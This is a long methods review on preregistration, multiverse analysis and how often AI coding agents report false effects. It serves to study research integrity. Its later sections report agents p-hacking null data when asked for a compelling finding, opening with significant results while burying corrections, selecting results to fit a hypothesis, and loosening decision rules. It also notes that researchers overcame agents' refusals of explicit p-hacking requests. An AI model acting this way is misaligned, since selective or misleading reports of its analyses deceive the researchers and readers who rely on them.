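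Fourteen of the models came out before the registration and six after it. The registered test compared the last of the earlier models, GPT-5.4, with Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 49% to 97%, and even that is too narrow because the cases all involve the same two models. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of pilot models. Using the model before it, GPT-5.3 Chat, would have given five out of five.

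### Attempts to beat the protocol

A dishonest researcher could choose a configuration that seems likely to keep producing a false effect. Thomas and colleagues tested two ways of choosing one, by registering either the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model or the one that had produced false effects most often so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more. When they considered one company's models at a time, it was at least 50%, though with few cases for each company. It also stayed high at other thresholds for a false effect, except very low ones.

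A safeguard could block false effects simply by making every effect harder to find. To check this, the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really did have fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. When the previous model had found an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the previous model did when retested on resampled diaries, so there was no sign of a loss of statistical power.

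Waiting for a newer model doesn't help prevent false findings unless the researcher also commits to a configuration. Four of the six later models showed a false effect with at least one configuration. In the food diary task, 15 of the 18 usable models did, so a researcher who could search all 11 configurations would usually have found a false effect. Committing to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have produced one only 27% of the time.

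### How much of this is chance?

When researchers select a result because it is extreme, luck is usually part of the reason it was extreme, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain much of the mitigation rate. False effects occurred in 12% of the usable combinations for the reviews and 24% for the diaries. If they had been scattered at random, about 88% and 76% of them would have disappeared on the next model. The observed mitigation rates were slightly lower, so they are no evidence that a new model does anything special to remove false effects.

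The threshold for the diaries was also lenient, since a fair coin comes up heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small shifts, and they note that a conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%. Only two of the 184 diary results reached that level.

Two of the configurations provide a rough check on the noise. They used the same prompt at temperature 0 and differed only in top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most likely words. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most likely word, so top-p should make no difference. In the diary task, eight models showed a false effect with at least one of these configurations, but only four showed it with both, so two practically identical runs disagreed for the other four models.

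A fairer test of the protocol would compare the next model with the old model on fresh reviews and diaries. Thomas and colleagues made a similar comparison for real effects but not for false ones. Fresh data would remove false effects due to luck but not those due to a slanted prompt, because the prompt would bias the old model's results on new reviews too. A new model might be less affected by the slant, so the protocol could remove some false effects that an ordinary held-out test would miss.

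### Biases that models share

Some false effects carried over from one model to the next. When classifying ten reviews at once, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 3% as AI, as did the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The one after that, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%. In the diary task, a prompt with worked examples produced false effects on four successive models from two companies. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so a new release isn't a fully independent check. To detect a bias that all models share, researchers need a standard outside the models, such as a sample of answers that people have labelled carefully.

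The trial also covered only two yes-or-no tasks. Most safety experiments involve longer answers or sequences of actions, and shared biases may be more or less common in those settings.

### When the model is the subject

In these tasks the model is a measuring instrument. The share of 2020 reviews that were written by AI doesn't depend on which model measures it, so if two models disagree, at least one is wrong. But a safety claim is usually about the model itself. If researchers find that one model hides its mistakes and a later one doesn't, the first finding may have been false, or the models may differ.

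Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true of the first model. A test on the next model has a 60% chance of showing the same effect if the finding is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. A positive result would raise the probability of the first finding to 92%, while a negative result would lower it to 30%, which is far from refuting it.

Researchers can learn more by registering the test on the new model together with a repeat on the old model that uses new cases.

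| Old model | New model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The finding holds for both models |
| Effect | No effect | The models differ |
| No effect | No effect | The first result was false |
| No effect | Effect | Unclear without a further test |

The plan should include a direct test of the difference between the models. Suppose honesty training reduces lying by 10 percentage points in the old model and 6 in the new one, each with a standard error of 4 points. The first reduction is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 and could easily be due to chance.

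All of this requires the old model to remain available. It also helps to decide in advance whether the claim is about the next release or the next generation. A release ten days later may be a minor update, and a successful test on it would be weak evidence about a much more capable model.

### Marin's registered loss

The Marin project has registered predictions about models that did not exist yet, because their training had not begun. Marin is an open project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. The team publishes its code, data recipes and training logs. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes how the team registers a forecast before each big training run and streams the run live.

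The forecasts are about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. In spring 2026 the team started training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for any one token, and registered a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). In the usual units, a model with that loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 10.5% on (geometric) average. The run's final loss was lower than predicted, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that it was within 1% of the prediction.

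Forecasts for other runs have also been close. An earlier registered prediction, for a model with 25 billion parameters, was accurate to within 0.2%, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The team based it on smaller models that used 300 times less computing power. Dial reports that another large run, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target.

For its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, the team published a predicted score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the prediction as a lower bound on performance, because the team would keep improving the model during training. By the time the run ended on 5 November 2026, the team had updated the mix of training data and lengthened the passages the model trained on. A lower bound usefully sets a minimum for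 performance, but it is a weaker test of the forecasting method. If the model does better than predicted, readers can't tell whether the improvements helped or the original forecast was too pessimistic. The team could separate these explanations by registering the expected effect of each change before making it.

### Why behaviour is harder to predict

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so chance variation mostly cancels out. It also tends to fall smoothly as models grow, which lets researchers fit a curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. Marin's team makes this easier by choosing designs it expects to scale predictably, which a safety researcher who studies other companies' models cannot do.

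Even ordinary test scores are less smooth. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 35% to the most likely wrong answer. A larger model might assign 30% to the right answer and still get the question wrong. The score jumps once the right answer overtakes the wrong one. Marin found that its smaller models scored close to chance on such tests even as the underlying probabilities improved steadily. The team therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then uses results from other models to convert them into scores.

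A similar approach might work for some safety claims. Researchers could track the probability that a model assigns to a deceptive answer, which may change long before the model starts choosing that answer. But they would have to show that this probability predicts what the model does in longer tasks. Deception also depends on the prompt and on training after pretraining, while Marin's loss forecasts cover only pretraining.

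Even forecasts of loss can be overconfident. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extend a curve to much larger training runs. Researchers should therefore register a range as well as a single number, and calculate the range with a method that has worked on earlier jumps of similar size.

### Terms for a registration that lasts years

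Marin's team could check its forecasts within months. A claim about AI systems in 2029 needs more detailed terms, because models, definitions and researchers' jobs will change. The hypothetical registration below tests a theory that more capable models will keep lying when lying benefits the company using them.

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model will lie to customers in at least 20% of 600 dialogues in which a lie would benefit its employer. |
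| Model | The downloadable model that ranks highest on a named public index on 1 June 2029. |
| Preserved instrument | Two archives hold the sealed prompts, the code and a downloadable judge model. |
| Adjudicator | A named researcher outside the team, with a named replacement. |
| Interim checks | We will run the test in June 2027 and June 2028, using separate sets of prompts, and will register a forecast before each. |
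| End date | 31 December 2029. If nobody has run the test by then, we will record the prediction as untested. |
| Void if | The final prompts leak before the test, or the judge disagrees with human graders on more than 10% of a sample of 200 answers. |

The team needs to keep every part of the test that turns a model's answers into a result, including the judge, because a developer may withdraw a hosted judge long before 2029. Even a preserved test can become outdated, because future models may recognise it as a test or communicate in ways that the judge misreads. If the team needs a new version, it should run both versions on the same models for a while so that readers can compare the results.

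Someone other than the authors has to decide whether a model qualifies and what counts as a lie, because the authors have too much at stake. This adjudicator could rule on a dozen invented borderline cases at the start, so that later readers can see what the words meant in 2026.

**Interim checks** give readers some evidence before the final date. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted AI performance on benchmarks for 2024 and 2030 but not for 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the forecasts therefore couldn't be fully scored in 2023, though a 2024 forecast was clearly wrong if AI had already exceeded it. Interim checks can also reveal faults in the test while there is time to fix them. They shouldn't give researchers extra chances to declare success.

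An end date matters because, without one, a prediction such as "future models will lie" can never be shown to be false. The end date also settles what happens if the company changes its plans or the index closes. A prediction that hasn't been tested by then should stay on the record as untested, because researchers might otherwise describe it as never refuted.

The conditions that void a prediction are the easiest part to abuse. Suppose a false theory has a 50% chance of making a correct prediction, and its proponents void half of their failures. Two thirds of the remaining predictions will then look successful. The conditions therefore have to be few and easy to check, and the adjudicator should apply them before anyone knows the result. In the example, the adjudicator would learn how often the judge and the human graders agreed, but not how often the model had lied.

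## If every reasonable analysis can be run, is committing to one still useful?

A registered plan usually commits researchers to one analysis, even when several would be equally defensible. This stops them from choosing an analysis based on its result, but readers still can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the finding. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable specification (a complete set of choices that turns a question and data into a result) and report the spread of results. AI agents can now list the specifications as well as run them, so committing to anything in advance may seem unnecessary.

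### How a multiverse works

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method with data from a study of women's religiosity. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious at fertile points in their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). To get this result from the questionnaires, they had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. listed two to five options for each choice, taken where possible from earlier papers by the original researchers. This gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones.

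Only 7 of the 120 specifications gave a significant result. In a second, larger study by the same researchers, 88 of 210 did. If the researchers had registered one of those 210 at random, they would have had a 42% chance of a significant result, and either way readers would have seen a confirmatory test with no sign of a problem. Steegen et al. therefore argue that preregistration doesn't show how fragile a result is.

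Laying the results out in a grid shows which choices matter. The second study also measured social attitudes, and that result depended heavily on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. It was nearly always significant when Steegen et al. counted these women as single, and never when they counted them as in a relationship. More analysis of the same data can't settle which classification is right, but a clearer question in the next survey could.

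### Specification curves and the joint test

The psychologists Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who simulated p-hacking in 2011, developed a similar method that includes a formal test. *Specification Curve* (2015) defines a specification as reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. Researchers run all of these, or a random few thousand if there are too many. They then plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with marks under each one to show the choices behind it.

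Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had answered it with four letters proposing other analyses in which the effect disappeared. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, which differed in the storms excluded, the measure of femininity and the type of regression, among other things. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 of them were in the predicted direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specifications all use much the same storms and so tend to be wrong together.

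The joint test measures how often a set of results this favourable would arise if names had no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In the real data, 37 specifications were statistically significant. At least 37 were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the joint p-value was 0.85. Even the near-unanimous direction of the estimates had a p-value of 0.16.

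One finding from an experiment with fictitious job applications held up much better. In 85 of 90 specifications, applicants with distinctively Black names got significantly fewer calls from employers (joint p < 0.002). The experiment's other claim, that these applicants gained less from a stronger résumé, was significant in only 13 of the 90. Its joint p-value was 0.16 when Simonsohn and colleagues counted significant results, but 0.03 when they used the median effect. Being able to choose between these summaries after seeing the data therefore gives researchers another degree of freedom.

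Shuffling is suitable when the treatment was randomly assigned. For other data, researchers can use bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the original data in a way that makes the null hypothesis true. Both approaches can correct for some faulty analyses. In a simulation in the supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), *Specification Curve Analysis*, a regression that didn't suit the data gave false positives more than 40% of the time in each of five specifications. The joint test kept the rate at about 5%.

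### A safety benchmark with 24 specifications

In the invented experiment described earlier, researchers train 20 copies of a model on honest customer-service dialogues and 20 on random ones. They could use any of three reasonable system prompts and either of two judges, count refusals as honest or exclude them, and measure only false statements or all misleading answers, including omissions. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. Only the prompts require new dialogues, because the other choices only change how researchers grade or count the saved answers.

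The table gives invented results, as the reduction in percentage points after honesty training. Reductions of 4 points or more are statistically significant.

| Measure and prompt | Judge A, refusals honest | Judge A, refusals excluded | Judge B, refusals honest | Judge B, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, prompt 1 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| False statements, prompt 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
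| False statements, prompt 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| All misleading answers, prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All misleading answers, prompt 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All misleading answers, prompt 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Half of the results are significant, and the median reduction is 4 points. These figures are not very useful, because whether a result is significant depends entirely on which measure was used. Changing the judge moves the average result by about 1 point and changing the refusal rule by about 2, while changing the measure moves it by more than 7. The sensible conclusion is that training reduced false statements but did not clearly make the model less misleading. A team that had registered only one measure would have reported a success if it chose the first and a failure if it chose the second.

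If the judges had disagreed instead, the researchers would have had a measurement problem. They could have asked people to grade a sample of the answers and dropped the judge that did worse. Without that check, they would have had to report that the result depended on the judge.

For the joint test, the researchers would shuffle the labels "honesty-trained" and "comparison" among the 40 copies and recalculate all 24 results each time. They have to shuffle whole copies rather than single dialogues because each copy received one kind of training. An experiment with only two copies per group would be too small, because there are only six ways to assign the labels and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/6, or 17%.

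### AI agents as analysts

Before AI agents could analyse data, the main alternative to listing specifications by hand was to recruit many teams. In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Such projects take months or years to organise.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents that dataset and two others, one from a trial of AI help with programming and one from surveys of American voters. The agents used four models and had five kinds of instructions, from a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. Every agent had to estimate the same specified quantity, so they couldn't disagree merely because they had answered different questions. An AI auditor read the full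 record of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them.

Agents still reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Depending on the dataset, the p-hacking prompt raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the sceptical prompt. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of those with a neutral prompt. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

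Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving agents a belief could be enough to shift the results they reported. They told agents to be rigorous but gave them opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications and chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap in reported results between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing beliefs in an earlier study. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports across the four questions.

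These two findings may be compatible. In the first round, Miao and colleagues' agents got nearly the same results whatever their assigned belief. Their results diverged as they saw earlier results and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a specification to report. A belief may therefore affect a long search much more than a single analysis, and a reviewer who sees only the final report can't tell how long the search was.

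### From 150 agents to eight sessions

Another experiment with AI analysts copied a finance project in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about stock markets. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and asked them to test six similar hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human project took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

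One choice often explained most of the disagreement. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Across the six hypotheses, the width of the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates varied from 0.43 to 10.69 percentage points a year.

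Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the spread in the agents' results. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed it. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same measure, but mostly through imitation. Among the agents measuring volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is therefore poor evidence that they have found the best method.

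Most of the 150 agents had rediscovered the same few choices, so Gao and Xiao designed a procedure, agentic multiverse analysis, that uses only eight agent sessions per study. One agent reproduces a published result, then another lists the possible choices. A third rejects invalid options and selects the significance test before any agent runs the alternatives. Other agents write the code, check it and compare the results with what the authors wrote.

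Gao and Xiao applied this approach to ten published management studies, at a median cost of $56 each, and ran 1,755 specifications in total. Most results kept the published direction, but many lost statistical significance. In one study, all 216 specifications gave the same direction and 30% were significant. In another, none of the 180 specifications was significant. Gao and Xiao did not choose the ten studies entirely at random, so these figures don't show how fragile the field's results are overall.

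A high share of significant specifications can also mislead when the specifications share a flaw. In one of the ten studies, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published claim, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

### The agentic bootstrap

The joint test asks whether a whole set of results could have arisen without a real effect. Miao and colleagues wanted to know whether one reported result is typical of the results that other reasonable analyses would give. They call their measure the m-value:

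m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of a randomly chosen reasonable analysis of the same data. In the honesty table, only one of the 24 results is as high as 11 points, so a team that reported only that result would have an m-value of 2/24, or 0.08. Eight of the 24 results are at least 8 points, so an 8-point reduction would have an m-value of 0.67.

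Miao and colleagues estimate m-values for real studies with a procedure called the agentic bootstrap. An AI model writes several research personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral persona. Many agents then analyse the data in these roles, and the software logs every specification they try, including those they don't report. An AI review removes analyses with major errors, and the rest serve as the comparison set.

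For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced 4,392 usable specifications for about $100 in total. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of people.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 results from 42 human teams with this set and found that 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, where 5% would be expected. They consider this consistent with selective reporting. But the human teams may also have used reasonable methods that the agents rarely tried, since about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had used. An m-value can't distinguish between these explanations. A high m-value also doesn't make a claim true, because a typical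 result can come from a flaw that most of the analyses share.

### Should every specification count equally?

Researchers often summarise a multiverse by its median effect or its share of significant results, which weights every specification equally. This can badly understate a real effect, as Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They simulated a study of 300 people in which inflammation increased depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. They then ran every combination of 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, for a total of 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant.

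Most of those specifications were poor. Some relied on a single unreliable blood marker when a combination of markers would have been more accurate. Others adjusted for fatigue, which distorted the estimate because inflammation and depression both caused fatigue in the simulation. If a study has five choices, each between a better and a worse option, only one of the 32 possible specifications uses the better option every time.

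Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating options as interchangeable only when there is good reason to expect them to work equally well. If one option is clearly better, researchers should use it. If they don't know which is better, or if the options answer different questions, they should analyse them separately. In the simulated study, this left two sets of six specifications, one that adjusted for fatigue and one that didn't, because a researcher with real data might not know what causes what.

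The same rule would split the honesty table in two, because a false statement and a misleading omission are different things. It would also exclude a judge that often disagrees with careful human graders, no matter how many published papers have used it.

### Who chooses the set?

A researcher can also p-hack a multiverse by choosing which analyses go into it. Suppose the honesty researchers add two more measures of false statements, such as whether the model lies in its first reply, and these give similar results. The share of significant specifications rises from 12 of 24 (50%) to 36 of 48 (75%), although the new measures add no information about misleading omissions. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that experts will choose different sets of analyses, but argue that manipulating a whole set unnoticed is harder than manipulating a single analysis.

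*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025), a tutorial in *Psychological Methods*, suggests asking a group of researchers to help build the set of reasonable analyses. AI agents could do some of this work for much less money, but agents that use the same model tend to make the same choices. In Gao and Xiao's market experiment, every agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 used one measure of market efficiency, and 87% of those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the year-to-year comparison that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

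Using another company's model helps to some extent. When Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat their assessment of the ten management studies, it reached the same overall verdict on six. For one of the others, the share of specifications supporting the published claim was 10% in the first assessment and 46% in the second, because none of the second model's specifications adjusted for an existing trend. For another, the shares were 0% and 38% because the two models tended to use different significance tests. Someone who wanted a particular answer could run both assessments and publish the more convenient one.

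### What is left for registration to do

A multiverse shows how much a result depends on the analysis of one dataset, but not how that dataset came about. AI researchers can often collect new data in minutes, so they could run all 24 specifications on one batch of dialogues after another and publish the first batch that looks good.

Registration can prevent this by fixing which data will be used, which specifications belong in the set and what pattern of results would support the claim. Simonsohn and colleagues suggested in 2015 that researchers could preregister their specification curves. Committing to a single analysis still makes sense when one is clearly best. When several are equally good, committing to the whole set protects against selective reporting without making the conclusion depend on an arbitrary choice.

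To build the set, the researchers could ask people who know the subject and agents from at least two companies to propose options separately, so that they don't copy one another. They would record every proposal and give a reason for each one they reject. They would then test the code on pilot data with shuffled labels, which should rarely produce a positive verdict. For the honesty experiment, the registration might include these entries:

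| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | One batch of new dialogues from 40 newly trained copies, using 600 cases for each prompt. We will not collect a second batch. |
| Question 1 | Does training reduce false statements? We will run 12 specifications: 3 prompts × 2 judges × 2 refusal rules. |
| Question 2 | Does training reduce all misleading answers? We will run the same 12 specifications with this measure. |
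| Rejected options | A third judge, because it agreed with human graders on only 70% of pilot answers. |
| Joint test | We will shuffle the training labels among the copies 10,000 times and compare the median reductions. Each question needs p < 0.025, because there are two. |
| Supported | The joint test is significant, and the median reduction is at least 5 points for every prompt, judge and refusal rule taken separately. |
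| Depends on a choice | The joint test is significant, but the median falls below 5 points for at least one option. We will name that option in the abstract. |
| Not supported | The joint test is not significant. We will not describe this as proof of no effect. |
| Late ideas | We will report any specification we think of later under a separate heading, and it will not affect the verdict. |

If the joint test for false statements were significant, the results in the earlier table would support the first claim, since the smallest median for any option is 6.5 points. They would not support the second claim, because its median reduction is 1 point, below the 5-point threshold.

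The rule for a mixed result would be the easiest for researchers to bend afterwards. Someone who sees the effect vanish with judge B can usually find a reason to distrust judge B. A good reason will still hold in a second experiment, where they can register judge A alone.

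## How often do AI agents find effects that are not there?

In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. How often an agent reports a false effect depends heavily on what the user asks for. To count false positives, researchers have to give agents data that contains no real effect. Experiments with many AI analysts have mostly used data where nobody knows the right answer, so they show how much the results vary but not how often they are false positives.

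### Neutral questions and stated beliefs

Even a neutral question can produce a false positive if it is open-ended enough. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, behavioural data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A search like this can easily produce such a result by chance, because ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, of which about two would be significant at the 5% level.

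Agents have less room to find spurious effects when they test a specific hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, much like the human teams (8 of 72). The true effect is unknown, so these aren't false-positive rates, but neither agent favoured a positive answer. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 models per run, 2.6 times as many as it had planned.

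Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces this support. The average estimates hardly changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 runs and Codex in 4, and the differences from the earlier runs could easily be due to chance.

This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, whose agents' results followed their assigned beliefs, but the difference may lie in the models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues used, 22 of 37 agents reported a significant result in the direction of their assigned belief. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. They also repaired a faulty merge in the published data file, which made little difference. They cite Queen and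 Zou, who found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months, which is a reason to be cautious about the reassuring result too.

### Requests for a compelling finding

GPT-6-Luna ignored an assigned belief, but it almost always found a false effect when Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. They told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, encouraged it to explore the data, and asked it to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

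| Agent | Reported p ≤ 0.05 | Median number of tests it said it ran | Corrected for multiple tests | Gave the corrected value in the opening | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

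The last four columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

Testing each outcome once at each date would take 18 tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant about 60% of the time. The agents could also look at subgroups and change the control variables, and they typically ran many more than 18 tests. Hundreds of tests will almost always produce at least one significant result. Opus 5.5 doesn't seem to have searched less, so its lower rate probably reflects restraint in choosing what to report.

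The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data with no effects, they got false positives only about 4% to 6% of the time. *Inference After Coding Agents* attributes the problem to the agent choosing its analysis after seeing the results. The problem was not the agent's ability, which *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes from its integrity.

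Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published experiments, in case their simulated data had made false findings unusually likely. In two they shuffled the records of who had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 datasets.

Most of the agents corrected for multiple tests without being asked, but a reader who looked only at the opening would usually have missed the correction. The agents never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding. The corrections also had no sound basis, because each agent counted the tests it happened to run on one dataset. It would have run different tests on other data, which is the problem of forking paths again. In a reanalysis of a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers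 gave it random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

### Outright requests to p-hack

Agents are more careful when a request is obviously improper. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions on data from four published studies that had found no effect. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct, but the researchers found ways to overcome these refusals. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a similar weakness. In a test of requests for help with academic fraud, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when it was made only once, but did less well in longer exchanges.

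An agent's refusal of an improper request is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when a request sounds ordinary. Nobody in the employment experiment asked for misconduct. A researcher might write the same prompt in good faith and never learn how many tests the agent ran to get its answer.

### A verdict that changed without the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues also told their agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis about immigration.

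| Instruction | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Test it, with a stated belief that it is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that fit it best | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates barely changed. The share of its statistical models with a significant negative effect rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction did almost nothing.

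The verdicts could change because the agent often had no rule for turning dozens of estimates into a conclusion. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six coefficients were negative with p < 0.05. None of those 11 runs supported the hypothesis. Under the pointed instruction, only 8 plans included a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one supported the hypothesis.

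Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly left rules out and seldom weakened them. Missing rules can't fully explain why runs supported the hypothesis, because the paper's totals imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule also did. The paper found that the agent loosened its standard in three runs. In one, it accepted p = 0.10 as good enough, and in another, it counted the direction of the estimates instead of using the test its main specification called for.

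A registration that fixes only the data, model and measures would not have settled any of this. The registration also has to fix the decision rule, and an agent that has already been told which answer the user wants shouldn't write that rule. With a registered rule such as the honesty experiment's 5-point threshold, the agent would only have to report whether the results met it, and a separate program could check that report.

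### Product tests at Meta

Similar pressure arises in commercial work. Companies use A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users, to decide what to launch. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with these tests. A language model chooses which procedures to run, and conventional code calculates every number in the agent's reports.

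This arrangement prevents invented numbers but not p-hacking. In some sessions the agent recommended techniques such as dropping days with unfavourable results. Some users asked it whether their version was significantly better in any seven-day period. If a four-week test has no real effect, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of its four separate weeks will be significant at the 5% level, and more if the seven days can start anywhere. Daley and colleagues show that the problem occurs in practice but give no figure for how often.

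Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added after the results, and tests extended after someone saw interim results. Staff may still look anywhere when trying to find a fault. Daley and colleagues say that launch decisions should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration fixed before the test began.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

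Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a preregistered plan. Researchers can reset an agent and run it many times to measure how strongly its choice of analysis depends on the result. This wouldn't work with a human analyst, who can't forget a dataset and start again.

1. The agent explores the full data and reports one analysis, with a p-value of u.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples, typically a tenth of the data, and run the agent's code on each. They separate the subsamples where the p-value is u or lower from those where it is higher.
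3. They reset the agent and give it the original prompt with one of the subsamples, then repeat this for many subsamples from both groups.
4. They count how often the agent chooses the same analysis again.

Let a₁ be the share of replays that choose the original analysis when its p-value is u or lower, and a₀ the share that choose it when its p-value is higher. The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

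If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is u or lower with probability u. The numerator is therefore the chance that the agent picks this analysis and gets a p-value of u or lower, and the denominator is the chance that it picks this analysis whatever the result. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

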